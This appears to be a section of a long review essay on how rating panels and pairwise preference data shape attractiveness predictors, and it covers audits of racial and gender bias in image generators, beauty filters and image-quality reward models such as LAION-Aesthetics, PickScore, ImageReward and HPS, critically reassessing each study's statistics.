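This version assumes that people always choose the option they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who sometimes choose the other one, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a tenth of a population has the same tastes as some set of raters, but ten times as strong, and everyone else is indifferent. The average differences between options stay the same, but nine in ten people now answer at random. If only one person in a thousand has a preference, and it is a thousand times as strong, almost all the answers are random, whatever the ranking by average. A method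 that always worked would have to recover every possible ranking from nearly the same random data. Shirali and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee even slightly better results than guessing using an amount of data that depends only on the averages and not on how tastes vary around them.

The practical problem is milder than this proof might suggest, because nobody's taste in faces is a thousand times stronger than anyone else's. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that earlier work had established that one comparison per person is not enough even when all values lie between 0 and 1.

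The result applies to anonymous comparisons, which do not record who made each choice. If the same person compares the same two faces several times, their answers may show how strong the preference is, because under the Bradley–Terry model people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Aiyer and Shao calculate how many repeats a method needs to rank options correctly by average value. With the best methods, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' averages. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, while with a more obvious method it would quadruple them.

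This is encouraging mathematically, but it relies on Aiyer and Shao's questionable assumptions that each repeat is an independent draw and that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given strength of preference. Someone who picks A five times out of five may have a strong preference, or may have a mild one and remember their earlier answers. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

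When a population splits evenly between A and B, asking each person the same question twice can help show why. People will often switch answers if nobody cares which they pick, but almost nobody will switch if half love A and half love B. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how widely preferences vary and to partly correct the training for that variation.

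Averaging ratings avoids this problem only by assuming that the difference between a 2 and a 4 means the same thing to every rater.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless argue that the average is the natural target when one model has to serve everyone. Comparisons show only the differences between the values a person assigns to the options, so adding a constant to all of that person's values should not affect the result, and only a weighted sum of people's values has this property. Equal weights are then the obvious choice. The argument is sound if people's values are in the same units, which is hard to establish. Shirali and colleagues also say that how to combine preferences is a question for society and policy.

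### When averaging works well

If raters have similar tastes and make independent errors, all these methods estimate nearly the same ranking, and more data improves each of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pairwise training can give the same order as the average even when raters don't agree closely. This holds if people's deviations from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for every option, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape.

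Private taste in faces does not strictly satisfy this condition, since a person who likes one face will tend to like similar ones. But the majority and the mean will also agree about two faces under a weaker condition, that the gaps between each person's two scores are spread symmetrically around the average gap. The first worked example breaks this symmetry because the minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's. In SCUT-FBP5500, the ratings of most faces are about equally spread out, which makes such lopsided splits less likely. Mean ratings and pairwise training would therefore probably agree about most pairs of faces in that dataset, and disagree mainly about pairs with close averages or unusually divided ratings.

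The choice of panel still matters, because a panel's mean is the average of its groups' means, weighted by each group's share of the ratings. Builders can reweight pairwise data by group, as they can with ratings, but only if each comparison is linked to a group.

Reweighting cannot fully make up for having asked too few people from one group. Suppose 5 of a panel's 50 raters come from a group that makes up 40% of the population. If ratings vary equally within both groups, giving those five people 40% of the weight doubles the variance of the mean, making it only as precise as the mean of 25 raters chosen in the right proportions. Any quirks the five happen to share also get 40% of the weight in the score.

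## What models trained on attractiveness ratings reproduce

An attractiveness predictor learns from a panel's average ratings, which reflect the preferences its raters share. Critics claim that predictors copy those preferences, that AI enlarges the gaps between groups of people, and that AI-made faces change how people judge one another. Each claim needs different evidence. Predictors do copy their own panels closely. The evidence that they enlarge gaps is much weaker, though image generators may do so. One experiment suggests that generated faces can affect judgments of real people.

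### The Beauty.AI contest

In 2016, the company Youth Laboratories ran Beauty.AI, a beauty contest judged by algorithms. About 6,000 people from more than 100 countries sent in photographs. According to a Guardian article that Haverford College reposted, nearly all of the 44 winners were white, a handful were Asian, and only one had dark skin. In Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*, the project manager, Anastasia Georgievskaya, blamed a shortage of entries from some ethnic groups.

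The list of winners alone can't show whether that explanation is right. If the judging ignored skin tone, a contest would produce at most one dark-skinned winner about 35% of the time if 5% of entrants had dark skin, but only about 6% of the time if 10% did.

Beauty.AI is also an imperfect example of a model trained on ratings. Its algorithms scored youthfulness, skin quality, symmetry and resemblance to models and actors in databases, according to Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016). Whoever chose those models and actors therefore had some influence on who won.

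Rewarding only the top scorers can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow normal distributions with the same spread, and B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that admits half of group A admits 40% of group B, but one that admits 1% of group A admits only 0.5% of group B, which is half the rate. This can happen even if the model reproduces its raters' averages exactly.

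### Scores for different ethnic groups

Hamel and Busch trained one predictor on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty. They then used both to score about 84,700 photographs from FairFace, a collection of Flickr pictures with a deliberate balance of seven racial groups. They expected the MEBeauty model to treat the groups more equally because its training faces were more diverse. These were the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

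| Group in FairFace | SCUT-trained model | MEBeauty-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |

The SCUT-trained model's scores differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 21 possible pairings of the seven groups, and the MEBeauty-trained model's scores did in 19. Hamel and Busch conclude that both models are biased and that more diverse training faces did little to reduce the bias.

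In a sample this large, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. With about 12,000 photographs per group, a difference of roughly 0.025 standard deviations would be significant. With a difference that small, a random face from the higher-scoring group would outscore one from the lower-scoring group about 50.7% of the time.

The actual gaps were larger than that, but still modest. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 0.045 for the SCUT-trained model, or 0.18 points on the original five-point scale, and by 0.038 for the MEBeauty-trained model, or 0.34 points on its ten-point scale. The gap is about half the typical error on a single face for the SCUT-trained model and about a third for the MEBeauty-trained model. Group membership accounts for about 2% of the variation in rank under either model, as calculated from the published test statistics. So although the diverse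 dataset brought little improvement, there was also less to improve than the number of significant pairs suggests.

Neither model ranked White faces first. Some of the differences may also come from the photographs, since Hamel and Busch did not match them for age, sex or image quality.

Their main standard of fairness is that every group should have the same distribution of scores. This is a reasonable goal if the scores will decide who gets an opportunity, but it is a poor test of whether a model treats groups differently when their photographs aren't matched. If one group's set had more blurred pictures or older people, a model could fail the test without responding to ethnicity.

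Hamel and Busch also test for equal average errors, where the error is the difference between the model's score and the human rating. This test has the opposite weakness, because a model that copied a prejudiced panel perfectly would have no errors and would pass. FairFace has no attractiveness ratings, so the test is possible only on the two training datasets.

### Do predictors enlarge the gaps in their ratings?

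Hamel and Busch say that their results show AI amplifying society's biases. Their own figures allow a partial check, because they ran each model on the other model's dataset and list the average score and average error for each group. Subtracting the error from the score gives the average human rating. For the SCUT-trained model on MEBeauty's photographs, again on a scale from 0 to 1, the results are:

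| Group in MEBeauty | Human raters | SCUT-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Caucasian | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The highest and lowest groups were 0.11 apart in the human ratings and 0.10 apart in the model's scores. The gap between Caucasian and Black faces shrank from 0.10 to 0.09, while the gap between Caucasian and Asian faces grew from 0.04 to 0.09. In the opposite test, the MEBeauty-trained model scored Caucasian and Asian faces almost equally, although SCUT-FBP5500's raters had scored Caucasian faces 0.03 higher on average. The models therefore did not consistently amplify the gaps in the human ratings.

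The SCUT-trained model's group averages were less than half as far apart on FairFace as on MEBeauty, although Hamel and Busch also describe the bias as worse on FairFace. More pairs of groups differed significantly on FairFace mainly because it has about 33 times as many photographs.

A better test would compare a model's scores with its own panel's ratings of faces held out of training. Cross-dataset tests mix up the effects of different raters, different pictures and the model itself. They also require a model to score faces unlike any it was trained on. For example, SCUT-FBP5500 has no Black faces, so a model trained on it produces scores for Black people that are extrapolated from the panel's ratings of Asian and Caucasian faces.

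Even an accurate predictor can make group differences matter more than they do in the ratings. Suppose raters give two groups average scores of 3.2 and 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each group. The gap is a third of a standard deviation. A model can often tell from a photograph which group a person belongs to, so it can learn both averages exactly, but it will capture the differences between individuals less well. If a least-squares model's scores correlate with the ratings at 0.75 within each group, their standard deviation within each group will be only 0.45. The gap is still 0.2 points, but it is now 0.44 standard deviations, so it has more influence on who ranks near the top.

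Researchers can learn more about what a predictor responds to by editing one feature of a photograph, as the skin-tone experiments did. In *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024) trained a model on average ratings from four datasets, with SCUT-FBP5500 supplying 80% of the images. The model's scores correlated with held-out ratings at 0.86. The researchers then made the shapes of 100 faces from the London set more feminine or more masculine.

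The feminised versions scored higher for both women and men, although Fernandes and colleagues had expected masculine men to score higher. The difference was consistent but only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making faces symmetrical raised the scores of women only. They did not ask people to rate the edited versions, so the model may have learned a real preference for feminine features from its raters or picked up something else that goes with high ratings in those photographs.

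### Faces from image generators

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description. Developers do not normally train these generators on face ratings, although some use other models that score visual appeal to select training images or adjust the output. Most of the following research uses attractiveness predictors as measuring tools.

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (AJ Alvero and colleagues, October 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including systems from OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, from doctor to construction worker, and never mentioned looks. These and some simpler prompts produced 51,300 faces. The researchers scored the faces and 89,435 photographs of real people with the SCUT, MEBeauty and CelebA predictors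 described earlier.

On both the SCUT and MEBeauty measures, 24 of the 27 generators produced faces that scored significantly higher than the photographs of real people. The average difference was 1.23 standard deviations with SCUT, 0.94 with MEBeauty and 0.43 with CelebA. These figures depend heavily on the choice of photographs, more than three quarters of which came from FairFace. The SCUT difference was 1.98 against the Chicago Face Database and its extensions, but only 0.06 against the faces in MEBeauty. On the CelebA measure, the photographs in MEBeauty and SCUT-FBP5500 scored higher than the generated faces.

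Alvero and colleagues therefore also recruited 550 American adults, who rated 1,374 of the images from 1 to 7, with about 20 ratings per image. The photographs averaged 3.10, and faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The difference also appeared in each of six broad racial groups, and for both women's and men's faces. Compared with the automated scores, these ratings are much stronger evidence that people find generated faces more attractive than photographed ones, at least when they see only a cropped oval without hair or clothing.

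### How well the automated measures match people

The automated scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.48 for SCUT, 0.51 for CelebA and 0.61 for MEBeauty. Alvero and colleagues had chosen SCUT in advance as their main measure and set a minimum correlation of 0.50 for it, which it narrowly missed. Noise in the human averages explains little of the gap between these correlations and a perfect 1. If two individual raters correlate at 0.30, the average of 20 has a reliability of about 0.90, and correcting for that raises the three correlations only to about 0.51 to 0.64.

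The SCUT-trained model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with its own panel's ratings, but they predicted American adults' ratings of a different set of images much less well. Both the raters and the images changed, so we cannot tell which change mattered more.

The mismatch was especially clear for newer generators. According to the automated measures, the advantage of Midjourney's faces over photographs fell from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but human raters saw it grow from 0.97 to 1.62 points. An auditor using only the automated measures would have concluded that Midjourney's faces were becoming more ordinary.

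### Which groups scored lowest

The top-ranked group varied across the three measures. Faces from prompts with the word "White" came first under SCUT, and those from "Korean" prompts came first under MEBeauty. Men scored slightly higher than women under SCUT, while women scored almost a full standard deviation higher than men under MEBeauty. But faces from Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian prompts ranked in the bottom three under all three measures, with Nigerian last. Under SCUT and MEBeauty, White-prompted faces scored above Black-prompted and Nigerian-prompted faces for every generator.

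Such agreement could mean that the generators draw some groups less attractively, or that all three measures share a bias. Alvero and colleagues ran two checks. They first compared the gap between White and Black faces in generated images with the gap in photographs:

| Measure (scale) | Gap in photographs | Gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT (1–5) | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty (1–10) | 0.38 | 0.74 |
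| CelebA (0–1) | 0.03 | 0.17 |

If Black faces just scored lower on the measures by a fixed amount, the gap would be the same in both columns. For the other check, the researchers calculated how much higher each group's generated faces scored than photographs of the same group. White faces gained more than Black faces, by 0.73, 0.69 and 0.46 standard deviations.

Apart from their units, the two checks are the same calculation. Subtracting the scores of each group's photographs and then comparing groups gives the same result as comparing groups and then subtracting the gap in photograph scores. This removes a constant bias but not one that depends on the image. If smoother skin and better lighting raise a predictor's score by a full point for a White face and half a point for a Black one, making the same changes to every face will widen the gap. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.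 It is a particular concern for the SCUT measure, because its training set had no Black faces. The three measures also agreed least about individual Black-prompted faces, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.41.

The researchers then adjusted the scores for estimated age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur, and afterwards for 38 other attributes such as hair and makeup. In the SCUT scores, 77% of the gap between White and Black faces remained, and in the MEBeauty scores, 99% did. The gap disappeared in the CelebA scores, but the same network had produced both those scores and the attributes, so the adjustment may have removed what it was supposed to explain. Alvero and colleagues suggest that the generators attach aesthetic value to social categories more than to particular features. Alternatively, the predictors may respond to details of face shape that the listed attributes describe only roughly.

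This is still the best evidence so far that AI can widen a racial gap in attractiveness scores. But it is about generators, not predictors, and it depends on the predictors responding similarly to improvements in White and Black faces.

### Default faces and positive traits

Users also get a narrow range of people when they don't specify whom they want. In Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a Google image generator and an OpenAI one both produced people who looked white more than 96% of the time when given prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's generator produced more women, while OpenAI's produced more men.

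*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* covers 56,000 faces from four Western and four Chinese image generators. In six of the eight, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old. Young Black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, a quarter of what a generator without demographic bias would produce. The Chinese and Western generators had broadly similar biases.

The same paper reports that 46% of faces scored low in attractiveness when the prompt asked for a disgusted person, compared with 3.4% for a neutral prompt. The attractiveness predictor probably accounts for some of this difference. Part of it was trained on SCUT-FBP5500, where nearly everyone has a neutral expression, so it may give a low score to a grimace on any face.

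Image generators also associate attractiveness with unrelated positive traits. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to produce 13,200 faces from prompts that combined a race and gender with words such as "intelligent", "untrustworthy" or "attractive". They converted the images into lists of numbers, which are closer together for similar images. Among the faces of Asian and Black women, those prompted with positive traits were closer to the "attractive" faces, and those prompted with negative traits were closer to the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was weak or inconsistent for White faces.

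The researchers added Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a larger study of 26,400 faces. In Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the measure for each trait is

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

A positive value means that faces with the trait resemble the attractive faces more. In every racial and gender group, positive traits had positive values and negative traits had negative values, and all the results were significant except the one for sociable Asian men. In the newer generator, even women's faces generated with no trait in the prompt were closer to the attractive faces by one of the two distance measures, but men's faces were not.

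These associations seem real, but the extremely small p-values overstate the certainty. Comparing 200 images with 200 others gives 40,000 distances, which are not independent observations. The cause is also uncertain. If "happy", "sociable" and "attractive" faces all tend to smile, the smile alone could bring them closer together. Doh and colleagues measured resemblance to the faces the generator produces for an attractive person and did not ask people to rate the faces.

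They also tested three programs that classify faces as male or female. On women's faces from the older generator, one program was right 85% of the time when the prompt said "happy" and 29% when it said "unhappy". Another fell from 69% to 11%, while the third never fell below 91%. Accuracy on men's faces varied much less. The "unhappy" women tended to look older and wear less makeup, and the two weaker programs may have relied on makeup to recognise women. A narrow standard of female appearance can therefore cause errors even in systems that don't rate beauty.

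Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, looked for the features that image generators leave out. They produced 5,984 images with two generators and had 60 women in the UK judge 1,200 of them, with three women judging each image. In 86.5% of the answers, the women chose one of the three lightest of six skin tones, and in 74% they judged the person to look between 18 and 34. The skin-tone figure should be read with some caution because some prompts asked for blue, green or grey eyes, which are much more common in light-skinned people.

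Dinkar and colleagues expected the generators to be less likely to draw requested features that people often call ugly. A few images fit that expectation, such as women with full lips when the prompt asked for narrow ones. But overall, images from prompts with negative traits did not match their descriptions significantly worse than other images did, and the researchers say they can't draw a firm conclusion. Raters did judge the images from those prompts to be more sexualised.

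### Beauty filters

In *OpenFilter*, Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022) applied eight popular Instagram beauty filters to the photographs of real people in the FairFace dataset. The filters made similar changes to everyone, including fuller lips and a smaller nose. The researchers used face-recognition models to measure the distance between faces and found that filtered faces were more alike than the originals. The changes were small enough that recognition software still worked.

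Riccio and Oliver (2022), in *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, tested whether the common look was white. They took 5,000 faces from each of FairFace's seven groups and ran two race classifiers on the original and filtered versions. The average score for "White" rose in every group with both classifiers. On the first classifier, it rose from 4.4 to 7.2 out of 100 for Black faces and from 27.7 to 35.4 for Middle Eastern faces. On the second, it rose from 2.6 to 6.0 and from 28.6 to 32.1.

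These shifts are consistent in direction but mostly small, and the classifiers used to measure them are inaccurate. One classifier labelled no more than 40% of the original faces correctly in five of the seven groups, and tended to mislabel people as White. Riccio and Oliver recognise that part of the effect could come from the classifiers. Running the classifiers on photographs with ordinary blurring would help show how much.

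Instagram users who describe themselves as digital artists made these filters, so the common look doesn't necessarily come from a model trained on ratings. But if people post the filtered pictures and a dataset builder later collects them, raters will score faces already altered to fit someone's standard of attractiveness.

### Effects on judgments of other people

Filters might reduce the advantages of good looks by letting everyone look attractive. In *Lookism* (2024), Gulati, Lepri and Oliver report some support for this from the filter experiment described earlier, which used photographs of 462 people, but they also found that filters strengthened gender stereotypes. That experiment studied judgments of the person in the edited picture, while Alvero and colleagues tested whether attractive generated faces affect judgments of somebody else.

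The researchers asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which gave a baseline for how strict each person was. Participants then saw 20 more profiles. Twelve had photographs of real people and were identical for everyone. The other eight, mixed in among them, had one of three kinds of picture depending on the participant's group: unedited photographs, lightly retouched versions of the same photographs, or AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. The written qualifications in each profile were the same for all groups.

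These were the results for the twelve identical candidates:

| Pictures in the other eight profiles | Hireability (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) | Advanced to interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.26 | 5.22 | 77.4% |
| Retouched | 5.26 | 5.23 | 78.2% |
| AI-generated | 5.07 | 5.00 | 72.5% |

After the researchers adjusted for strictness, seeing the generated faces lowered hireability ratings by 0.15 points and trustworthiness ratings by 0.17. About one fewer candidate in 20 got an interview. All three effects were statistically significant, and the researchers had registered their main analyses in advance. The evidence for the trustworthiness effect was fairly strong, but the hireability and interview results were close to the significance threshold (p = 0.042 and 0.037), so a replication would be valuable.

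The experiment cannot show that attractiveness was the cause. The generated faces averaged a rating of 5.75, compared with 2.99 for the unedited photographs, but they also looked more polished and came from a different mix of ethnic groups. Earlier raters had recognised these eight faces as AI-generated 79% of the time, and participants who suspected that some pictures were fake might have become warier of every applicant. However, candidates with generated faces were rated slightly more trustworthy than those with unedited photographs.

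The effect was not strongest immediately after participants saw an attractive face, as it should have been if they were comparing each real candidate with that face. Nor did it grow detectably as they saw more generated faces. The retouched photographs had no effect, but the researchers had calibrated the retouching to raise a face's SCUT score by just 0.13 points. This might mean that mild retouching is harmless, or that any increase in attractiveness this small is too weak to matter.

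The eight generated faces also had a higher average attractiveness rating (5.75) than the output of any generator in the audit, where the highest average was 5.16. Ordinary generated images in adverts or on websites could therefore have a smaller effect. A future experiment could separate attractiveness from the other differences by adding a group that sees photographs of real people with the same average rating as the generated faces.

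## Audits of the reward models used for image generators

People tend to rate AI-generated faces as more attractive than photographed ones. Part of the reason may be that developers use general image scorers, which rate the quality of a whole picture, to choose what a generator learns from and which of its images to keep. The people whose ratings were used to train these scorers were not asked to judge anyone's looks. But many of the pictures they rated show people, so the scorers could still have learned to score some faces or skin tones higher.

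### Where developers use the scorers

Developers first use scorers to filter training images. LAION, a non-profit that collects web images for open AI research, scored 2.37 billion pictures with English captions. Its founder Schuhmann (2022) reports in *LAION-Aesthetics* that the team behind Stable Diffusion trained the model's first version on the roughly 600 million pictures that scored at least 5 out of 10. More recently, Baidu's ERNIE Team scored every candidate training image and showed the generator the higher-scoring ones more often, according to its *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026).

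Developers can produce several images for one prompt and keep the one a reward model scores highest, which is called best-of-n selection. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found that people preferred images chosen by its scorer, PickScore, to the generator's ordinary output 71% of the time.

A reward model can also be used to train an image generator. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) adjusted a generator's parameters directly to raise its pictures' scores on their reward model of the same name.

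### Whose judgments trained them

| Scorer | People who supplied the judgments | Their task | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | Photography contest voters and AI enthusiasts | Score a picture from 1 to 10 | CLIP |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | Choose between two images for their own prompt | CLIP |
| ImageReward | Workers hired through an annotation company | Rank images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | BLIP |
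| HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Rank images by appeal and match to the prompt | CLIP |

CLIP and BLIP are vision models that learned to connect pictures with text by training on huge numbers of captioned images. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are each built from one of these models, trained further on human judgments. For the LAION predictor, Schuhmann left CLIP unchanged and trained only a small model that turns CLIP's numerical description of a picture into a score.

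*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. About 60% of the training images were photographs from an English-language contest website, with around 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. The rest were logos rated by eighteen volunteers. Most pictures in the two smaller sets have a single rating, so the training target for each is one person's opinion rather than an average.

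Schuhmann also chose the final model by judging the rankings by eye, so one developer's taste had some influence in addition to the raters'. Some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but a simpler one produced the most appealing rankings in "our subjective view", according to the post.

The ImageReward researchers rejected applicants who agreed too little with them or with the other annotators. They also list departing from "the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" as one of the faults of image generators. Even after this screening, two annotators agreed on only 65% of comparisons, which is the rate we would expect if every pair of images split the annotators about 78 to 22.

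Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, were more tolerant of unusual taste and could hire someone who disagreed with their checkers but explained the choices well. They asked for both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", which mixes two questions that can have different answers. Only one contractor ranked each group of four training images, and each ranking became six comparisons, so the 645,090 training comparisons come from only 107,515 rankings. They acknowledge that they usually can't tell whether a disagreement is noise or a difference in taste. Repeated judgments by the same people would have helped distinguish the two.

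These projects arrived at different standards of quality. When Kirstain and colleagues tested scorers on choices made by their own users, PickScore predicted the choice correctly 70.5% of the time and the LAION predictor 56.8%, the same as guessing. Both PickScore's training data and Wu and colleagues' dataset are still in use, for instance in *FestDPO* (2026).

Judgments of looks could easily have entered ImageReward's training data. Of its 8,878 prompts, 3,360 asked for pictures of people. An annotator comparing two portraits may choose the one with the more attractive face, and the data include only the choice, not the reason for it. Pairwise training approximately follows the Borda count, so a mild preference shared by most annotators would remain in the trained model. It is unknown how often annotators chose based on looks. They found distorted or missing body parts in about a fifth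 of the images, so many of their choices were probably based on obvious errors rather than beauty.

### Pushing pictures towards higher scores

Many image generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left three generators unchanged and adjusted only the noise. They took 100 small steps of the form

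new noise = old noise + step size × direction in which the score rises fastest

with an extra term to keep the noise realistic. If a scorer responded only to picture quality, the person in the picture should have stayed much the same.

One set of prompts specified a man or a woman, often with a race and an everyday activity such as eating pizza. A separate classifier then rated each picture's level of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content as neutral, low, medium or high. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of pictures rated above neutral by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men.

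These changes are in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. Each picture counts as 1 if it is above neutral and 0 if it is not, both before and after optimization, so the average change is the final rate minus the initial rate. If 10% of the pictures had been above neutral at the start, the rate would have risen to 29% for women and 17% for men. Treating the changes as relative increases would wrongly give 11.9% and 10.7%.

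Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may flag women more readily than men. But they also measured bare skin with a different program, and found that it increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore's training data could be the cause. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made sexual images, but admit that some of these images remain in the dataset. PickScore may have learned from people choosing the more sexual of two pictures. Retraining it without those choices would test this.

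For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts such as "photo of a doctor" that mention neither race nor sex. They first searched for noise that produced an image of, say, a Black woman, and then optimized the noise. They classified the results by using CLIP to compare each picture with photographs from the Chicago Face Database, grouped by race and sex.

After pictures of Black people were optimized with ImageReward or HPS, the classifier labelled more than 80% of them as White. Across all non-White groups, the figure was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPS, and 36% when CLIP itself was the scorer. The classifier nearly always still labelled pictures of White people as White.

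This may overstate the scorers' bias. Generators rarely produce varied people from such prompts, so the researchers had to search for suitable noise. Almost any further change to that noise might bring back the generator's usual output, often a White person. But when the researchers lowered the scores instead of raising them, most pictures kept their original group, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the others became Black. Since the direction mattered, drift back to the default can't be the whole explanation. The classifier is a more serious worry, because it is a CLIP model and HPS began as one. Human labels would show whether viewers see the same change.

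Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of images that show the same face or scene with people of different races and sexes. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". When the prompt named an occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to images of the sex that is more common in that occupation.

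The occupation result may have little to do with taste. A scorer that rewards a good match to the prompt will favour a typical-looking nurse if its vision model learned from web captions what nurses usually look like. The racial ranking is harder to explain this way, because it hardly changed with the prompt. However, the images can also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

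### Which pictures pass the cut-off

For filtering, the question is which existing pictures a scorer keeps. Taylor and colleagues started with the 1.2 billion LAION images that scored at least 4.5. They then examined the 625,000 that reached 6.5, a cut-off that researchers often use to select high-quality pictures. Only about one image in 1,900 survives it. For each term in the captions, they calculated

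log (share of surviving captions with the term / share of all captions with the term)

A positive value means that pictures with the term survive more often than average.

Captions mentioning women survived more often than those with any other identity term tested, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ people survived less often than average. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians survived more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

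Captions mentioning African or Asian people were kept more often than those mentioning European, Caucasian or Latino people, so a simple preference for White people doesn't explain these results. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention in a caption that someone is White, so the captions that do mention it may belong to unusual pictures. The word "white" is an even less reliable sign of race, because it also appears in captions about dresses and walls.

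The result for women also has more than one explanation. More than half of the surviving pictures came from 25 websites, including several where artists and photographers show their work. If those sites have many polished portraits of women, a scorer that favours polished portraits will keep them whether or not it responds to the women's looks. Captions cannot show which explanation is right, and Taylor and colleagues did not compare portraits of similar quality. The first Stable Diffusion also used a far looser cut-off than 6.5, and that cut-off let through nearly a thousand times as many images.

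Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Of these, 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. None of the 177 showed African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian or Islamic works. Taylor and colleagues see this as evidence of an imperial, Western taste, which they connect to the Western photographers and AI enthusiasts who supplied the training scores.

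But none of the museum's 30,011 Greek and Roman images or 6,887 medieval ones reached 6.5 either, and only one of its 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. The predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects and high scores to realistic flat pictures, as Taylor and colleagues partly recognise. Among the mostly Western paintings on the website WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, passed, but only one of Picasso's 762 did. This bias could still keep much non-Western art out of training data.

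Taylor and colleagues suggest describing LAION's predictor as a measure of photorealism. The ERNIE Team reports almost the opposite problem, that it scores anime and AI-generated pictures too highly. The two criticisms are based on different images and different standards for what score an image deserves. The standard in the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* comes from raters with backgrounds in art, design and photography who had passed a test of aesthetic sensitivity. Baidu's own scorer predicted these raters' taste better than LAION's did, with a correlation of about 0.75 compared with 0.3, but these raters are a narrow group too.

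### Changing only the lightness of the skin

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) tested all four scorers with edited photographs. Xu (not the Xu who led the work on ImageReward) lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real face photographs from FairFace by 5, 10 or 15 units on the 0-to-100 lightness scale, leaving everything else unchanged. For comparison, Xu made the same edits to 54 generated images.

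On the real photographs, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores at or near the original skin tone and lower scores when the skin was made lighter or darker. Xu calls this a fidelity preference. To test whether it was specific to skin, Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin, and the penalty was about the same size for both scorers.

The pattern is less general than the paper's title implies. Only the LAION predictor penalised every kind of edit that Xu tried on the real photographs, including blurring and shifts in hue. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures. ImageReward showed no clear penalty for changes in skin tone, and HPS scored the altered versions very slightly higher than the originals.

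Xu also had each scorer choose the best of four candidates and compared the skin tone of its choice with that of a random pick. Xu measured skin tone in degrees of individual typology angle, which increases with lightness. On the real faces, one unit of lightness corresponds to about two degrees.

| Scorer | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 26.1° darker | None detectable |
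| PickScore | 5.2° darker | 3.2° darker |
| HPS v2 | 14.3° darker | 4.3° lighter |
| ImageReward | None detectable | None detectable |

Tested only on generated faces, the LAION predictor would have appeared to strongly favour darker skin. On real faces, its selections showed no such preference, and its scores slightly favoured lighter skin. Xu attributes the result on generated faces to other differences that appear when a generator draws people with different skin tones.

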